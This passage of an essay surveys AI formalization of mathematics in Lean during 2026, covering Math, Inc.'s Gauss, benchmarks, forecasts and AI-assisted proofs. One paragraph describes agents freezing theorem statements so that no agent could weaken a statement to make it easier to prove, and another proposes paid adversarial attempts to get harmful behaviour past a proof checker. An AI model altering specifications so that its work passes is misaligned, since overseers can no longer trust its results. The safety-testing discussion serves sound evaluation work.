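Poiroux told Scientific American that the company was too small to both improve its system and work with the team, so it concentrated on the system. He said it later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when the system completed the whole proof. He admitted that "we didn't fully consider the consequences". Math, Inc. gave a slightly different account in its announcement, where it said it had set out to complete the rest of the project. Both accounts can be true, since people are often surprised when an ambitious plan works, but if the company meant to finish the team's project, it could have told them.

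Math, Inc. credited the team by name and promised to help improve the code. Poiroux became a co-author of the team's progress report, which describes flaws in the code Gauss wrote. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated theorems already in Mathlib. According to the report, cleaning up the code was harder than generating it.

In March Avigad had described the community as "cautiously optimistic" about the collaboration, but by October Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had written in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that Math, Inc. had "tried to hijack" the project. The project's team had found the clean-up more trouble than it was worth, so it threw the code away and went back to doing the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. The formal statement was right and the proof was valid, but the people who had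 written the statement could not use the result, which illustrates the gap between a specification and what people want.

### Rivals and benchmarks

Math, Inc. released a free tool, OpenGauss, in March 2026. SourcePulse's *OpenGauss* describes it as a way to run and track many agents on one Lean project. It takes its proving instructions from an existing public collection and runs on other companies' models, so it reveals little about how Gauss itself works. Math, Inc. also published *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Each problem comes with its definitions and a finished statement, and a separate program checks that the submitted proof proves that statement and adds no axioms. Math, Inc. expected AI systems to solve nearly all of the problems within months.

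FormalQualBench tests proving much more than translation, because the definitions are already supplied. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tests whether an agent can supply them itself. In each of its 341 tasks, the agent receives a written proof and a formal target and must build the missing definitions and lemmas. Success depended more on the ability to build these than on the field of mathematics, and the forum had found Gauss's early work thin in this same respect.

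Other groups have since overtaken Math, Inc.'s published results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reported that dozens of Claude agents had written the proof in 11 days. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do next. The agents failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of all the statements and showed which proofs to attempt next. An AI system had formalized the theorem less than a year after Rute's joke about Lichtman, and nobody had to teach it the proof.

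Such work no longer needs a specialized company either. Armstrong formalized a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours, using $200-a-month subscriptions and fairly cheap models for most of the code. The agents wrote the key statements in Lean first and froze them, so that no agent could later make a statement easier to prove by changing it. Axiom Math, another start-up, leads Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, with 264 solved. In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues wrote the blueprint for a formalization by Axiom's prover, so Hariharan evidently had no objection to working with an AI company that collaborated with him.

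### How fast to formalize

These successes have led some people to call for formalizing all of mathematics at once. Lichtman has proposed a coordinated public effort and estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. Asher (2026) supports the plan in *Formalize everything, now!* because every project now rebuilds the same background. A recent AI disproof in geometry took about 33,000 lines assuming two results from number theory, and 1.2 million lines without assuming them. A shared library would let projects reuse such background instead of formalizing it again.

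Avigad and colleagues want such a library too, but they fear a rushed one. They argue that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", because it takes away the reward for doing the job well. They think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. Asher largely agrees about that code, which proves many background results only in the special cases it needs. The code takes over five hours to build on a 96-core machine.

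Repeated pieces of a proof can be proved once and reused, which shortens it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how much of this possible shortening proofs achieved in 96 of OpenAI's formal projects. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31%, compared with 73% in Mathlib. Part of the gap comes from automated tactics, since the figures were 55% and 86% among proofs that used none. Gauss was not in the sample, but the pattern matches what Hariharan's team found in its code.

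The warning seems right about quality, but less certain about incentives. Hariharan's team kept working after the machine had finished, which the critics fear nobody will do. But that team had the support of a Fields medalist and the leaders of the Lean community, and a lone graduate student might well have given up. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to carry on. Lee, a member of the team, recalls that they found a more direct proof of one technical step because the original would have been slow to formalize. There is less need to find a better proof when a system can work through the original.

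None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write for such readers in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* and treat building a library as a separate job. The issue matters more for Math, Inc., whose larger plans depend on reusing verified parts. The main theorem in the sphere packing code was correct, but nobody wanted to reuse the parts it was built from.

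### From translated proofs to safety

As of late 2026, AI systems can translate long, difficult proofs into Lean with far less guidance than Trinity needed. This supports Szegedy's old bet on autoformalization, but is weaker evidence that training a model on the results of Lean's proof checks produces a superior reasoner, because Rute could not tell whether Math, Inc. had trained a model or only organized existing ones, and Anthropic used a general-purpose model for Fermat.

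The safety claim has had no comparable test. In these projects the theorems were already known to be true, the main statements were short, and a failed attempt wasted only time and computing power. None of the systems had to act in the world, and nobody tried to make one get something harmful past the checker. In a fairer test, people would specify a piece of working software, Gauss would write and verify it, and outsiders would be paid to try to make the running program do something its owners did not want.

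## How soon AI surpasses mathematicians, and by what route

Szegedy has been predicting since 2019 that machines will overtake mathematicians, and he has given 2026 as the date more than once. Han has promised products by particular dates but does not seem to have given a date for superhuman mathematics, though that isn't evidence that he disagrees with Szegedy. Math, Inc. also made a forecast in its manifesto.

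| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy | April 2019 | Computers will beat humans at math within ten years | Largely true, more than two years early |
| Szegedy | By July 2023 | Computers will match or surpass mathematicians at solving problems by 2026 | False when the year began, largely true by November |
| Han | June 2025 | Liquid Metal, a faster successor to Infinibranch, will arrive in the last quarter of 2025 | Unclear |
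| Han | June 2025 | The model Magi One will arrive in the first quarter of 2026 | No sign of a release |
| Math, Inc. | Late 2025 | A first wave of mathematical breakthroughs will come in 18 months | True and early, through the work of larger companies |
| Szegedy | Early 2026 | AI will solve problems that humans can't "this year" | True on the ordinary meaning of "can't" |

Szegedy, then at Google, made the 2019 forecast in conversation with Kevin Buzzard. In *The future of mathematics?*, a talk at Microsoft Research that September, Buzzard (2019) said Szegedy expected computers to be "beating humans at math within ten years". Four months later in Pittsburgh, Buzzard (2020) repeated the forecast in a narrower form, that computers would be better than humans at finding proofs. It is fairer to judge the forecast by the narrower version, because mathematicians do much besides finding proofs.

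The 2023 forecast comes from a New York Times article summarized in Eponymous Pickle's *AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too?* (2023). By then, Szegedy had moved the date three years earlier. "By 2026" could mean before the start or the end of that year, and a lot happened during it. He discussed timing again in a September 2025 interview with TWIML AI, but the show notes include no dates.

Szegedy gave his latest forecast in Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. He said that models would at some point formalize proofs better than people do, and that they would soon create proofs from scratch, "and then, the game is over."

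Both of Han's dates come from his June 2025 talk. Morph planned to train Magi One from the start to split its reasoning among copies of a virtual machine. Han and Szegedy had moved to Math, Inc. by early 2026, so Morph may have dropped the model or continued the work under another name. Han ended the talk by calling verified superintelligence "future bound", his term for something so inevitable that it belongs to every possible future. The term doesn't specify when it will arrive.

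The manifesto is undated, but Math, Inc. appeared in public in September 2025 and the manifesto was online by the end of that year, so its 18-month period probably ends between March and June 2027. Math, Inc. also expected that agents would be able to work together for far longer stretches the following year. The Fermat formalization of September 2026 supports that prediction.

### The results of 2026

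In the spring, Szegedy's date still looked too optimistic. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some AI results in April were on par with discoveries in professional journals, but none was a "world-beating breakthrough". In June a project called First Proof gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems, and anonymous specialists marked the answers. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. According to The Aperiodical (2026), humans had solved all the problems and AI had made some progress. This comparison favours the humans a little, because the mathematicians who set the problems presumably knew the answers.

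The results in July were much stronger. A publicly available model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, one of several results from that month covered in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. The conjecture states that if a network of points and lines stays connected after the loss of any single line, one can choose loops in it that together run along each line exactly twice.

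The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials in the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or flips space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place. Alpöge's example has a determinant of −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result was "very exciting" and connected it with the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had talked about years earlier.

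QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that month on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. But these problems have known answers, so even a perfect score shows only that a model has caught up with the people who wrote them.

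The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October are a better test of Szegedy's forecast, because they deal with open problems. They contain solutions to or progress on 372 problems, though OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026). In "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate was therefore about 9%, counting partial progress, though very few mathematicians make progress on 372 open problems in a lifetime.

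Then in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most prominent open question in mathematics. The result gives a much tighter bound on the error in Li(x), an estimate of the number of primes up to x. The theorem that Gauss formalized allows an error that grows almost as fast as x. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error to a constant times √x·log x, and √x·log x is only about 28 million when x is a trillion. In October an AI had already proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which replaces √x with a larger power of x, with an exponent still below 1. Human experts had managed to unpack that proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Mathematics*.

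Nobody had worked through the November proof when it came out. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge's attempts to get readable text from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he posted a four-page note. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon had each compiled the code within hours. Sutherland then compiled it with a variant of Lean to guard against bugs.

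Szegedy had forecast AI that solves problems humans can't, and mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. But on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. It proposes a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a stronger statement. Many number theorists are withholding judgment because Masullo's earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed. If the new proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis was within human ability. Szegedy would still be right in the ordinary sense that AI now solves problems people have been stuck on for generations.

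*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* uses a much stricter standard. A "vastly superhuman" system would take a couple of hours to settle any problem that a mathematician could solve in about ten years. The October model probably falls well short, though nobody knows how many of the problems it couldn't solve would be solvable with ten years of human work.

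Szegedy's dates still look good compared with other people's. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet, at odds of 3 to 1, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers without human help that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a similar cost. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Forecasters on Metaculus expected a published AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, in about June 2035. That estimate includes time for peer review and appears beside isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020).

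Buzzard was also too cautious. In the talk where he relayed Szegedy's first forecast, he said that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would take $100 million and ten years. Seven years later, Anthropic's agents did it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Some time after ChatGPT came out, Buzzard guessed in *Will computers prove theorems?* that in ten years there would still be no machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis at the press of a button. That guess now looks very unsafe, even though Alpöge's work with Claude may have taken more than pressing a button.

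### What is left for mathematicians

Szegedy told Science News that "the problem-solving aspect of mathematics will basically vanish". Math, Inc. argues in its manifesto that AI "amplifies" the mathematician's role. These statements are mostly about different parts of the work, and Szegedy and the company both leave the choice of direction to people and most of the proving to machines. Szegedy expects people "to steer the exploration of mathematics to the areas that we actually care about". In the manifesto, agents check proofs and explore consequences while people ask the right questions.

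They do seem to differ over creativity. The manifesto lists creative leaps and the recognition of deep patterns among the things "only human intuition can provide", while Szegedy thinks real progress will show in AI's ability to reason in new and creative ways. The manifesto is also inconsistent, since it later promises agents that develop "entirely new mathematical frameworks" and discover patterns of their own. Szegedy's position is easier to defend because it depends on what people want, and they can keep caring about some questions more than others however capable the machines become. But steering may need far fewer people than proving does.

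So far, the division of labor has been roughly the one Szegedy describes. OpenAI's model worked through a list of existing problems. The mathematician Emily Riehl argued on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* that finding an interesting theorem to prove matters as much as proving it, and that there were not yet examples of AI finding one. This division may not last. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, reports that a Fields medalist left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award, while mathematicians were still saying that AI could execute but not choose a direction. The move shows where one very good mathematician thinks the interesting work will be, though not that AI can choose its own direction.

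Szegedy's remarks and the manifesto contain little about explanation, which many mathematicians consider the point of the subject. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. Maksym Radziwill of New York University objected to the Riemann proof on these grounds, telling Quanta Magazine that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". If Radziwill is right, the proof has created a lot of work for people, at least until AI systems get better at explaining their proofs.

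Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, raised a harder problem for Szegedy's view. He told Science News that he has stopped assigning homework because too many of his graduate students have AI do it, although they build intuition by struggling with problems. Someone who has never solved a hard problem may be bad at judging which ones are worth solving. If so, people could lose the ability to direct mathematical research within a generation of leaving the proofs to AI.

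### Whether training had hit a wall

*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes a Morph Labs post that calls the need for problems with known answers a "fundamental wall". This claim does not distinguish between the problems a model trains on and the problems it can solve. Students learn from textbooks with answers in the back, and some later prove new theorems. A model might likewise learn methods from solved problems and apply them successfully to unsolved ones. By the end of 2026, models had clearly solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Morph was wrong if the developers had trained these models only against known answers. But if they had used Lean as a source of rewards, Morph may have been right, and the industry may simply have adopted its solution.

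The Lean code that came with about 45% of OpenAI's papers does not show whether OpenAI used Lean to train its model. Latent Space, a technology publication, distinguishes verification in training from verification at inference, when people are using the finished model. OpenAI could have trained its model entirely on problems with known answers, then used it or a different model to translate the proofs into Lean. A model trained only with rewards from Lean could also write a paper in ordinary English with no code. The lack of Lean code in the other 55% of the papers does not settle the question either, since it may be missing only because Mathlib lacks the definitions a proof needs.

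A developer's account of the rewards it used would be direct evidence. It would be even better to train two copies of one model, one against Lean and the other against answer keys, and compare them on open problems. It remains unclear how OpenAI trained the October model, and the other evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence counts against Morph. In July 2025, weeks after Morph's post, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by both routes. The start-up Harmonic used Lean to check and refine its system's work, while Google's model reasoned in natural language. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so they fall within the limit Morph described. In May 2026 Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, recalled that a year earlier people had thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" to language models going beyond their training data.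 He told Castelvecchi (2026), writing in Nature, that it was "incredible" to see models making surprising connections between fields. But this obstruction is broader than Morph's, and Bubeck did not say in these remarks how OpenAI trained its models.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of Morph's claim. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a paper from August 2026, credits automatically checked rewards with substantial gains in mathematics and code, and warns that human supervision cannot keep up as models generate more experience. The warning is close to Morph's worry, but the gains need not have come from formal proof, because answer keys and test cases are automatic checks too. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* predicts that the big labs "will start" training on Lean proofs, which suggests that its authors, judging from outside the labs, did not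 think this was already common.

There is better evidence that formal proof helps a model after training. A Google system that searches for formal proofs solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Clark (2026) reports in *Mathematicians will soon be out of a job* that it cost a few hundred dollars per problem. Such a system can make thousands of bad attempts without a mathematician having to read them, because Lean rejects them.

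The wall was probably never as solid as Morph made it sound, though nobody outside the labs can be sure. Szegedy was more cautious in a 2019 draft of his position paper, where he argued only that formalization "might be still the most promising path" to general reasoning. Lean's importance is much easier to see in checking finished results, though even there it varies. Anyone can confirm the Jacobian counterexample with some algebra, but without Lean, mathematicians would have had no practical way to tell whether Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct.
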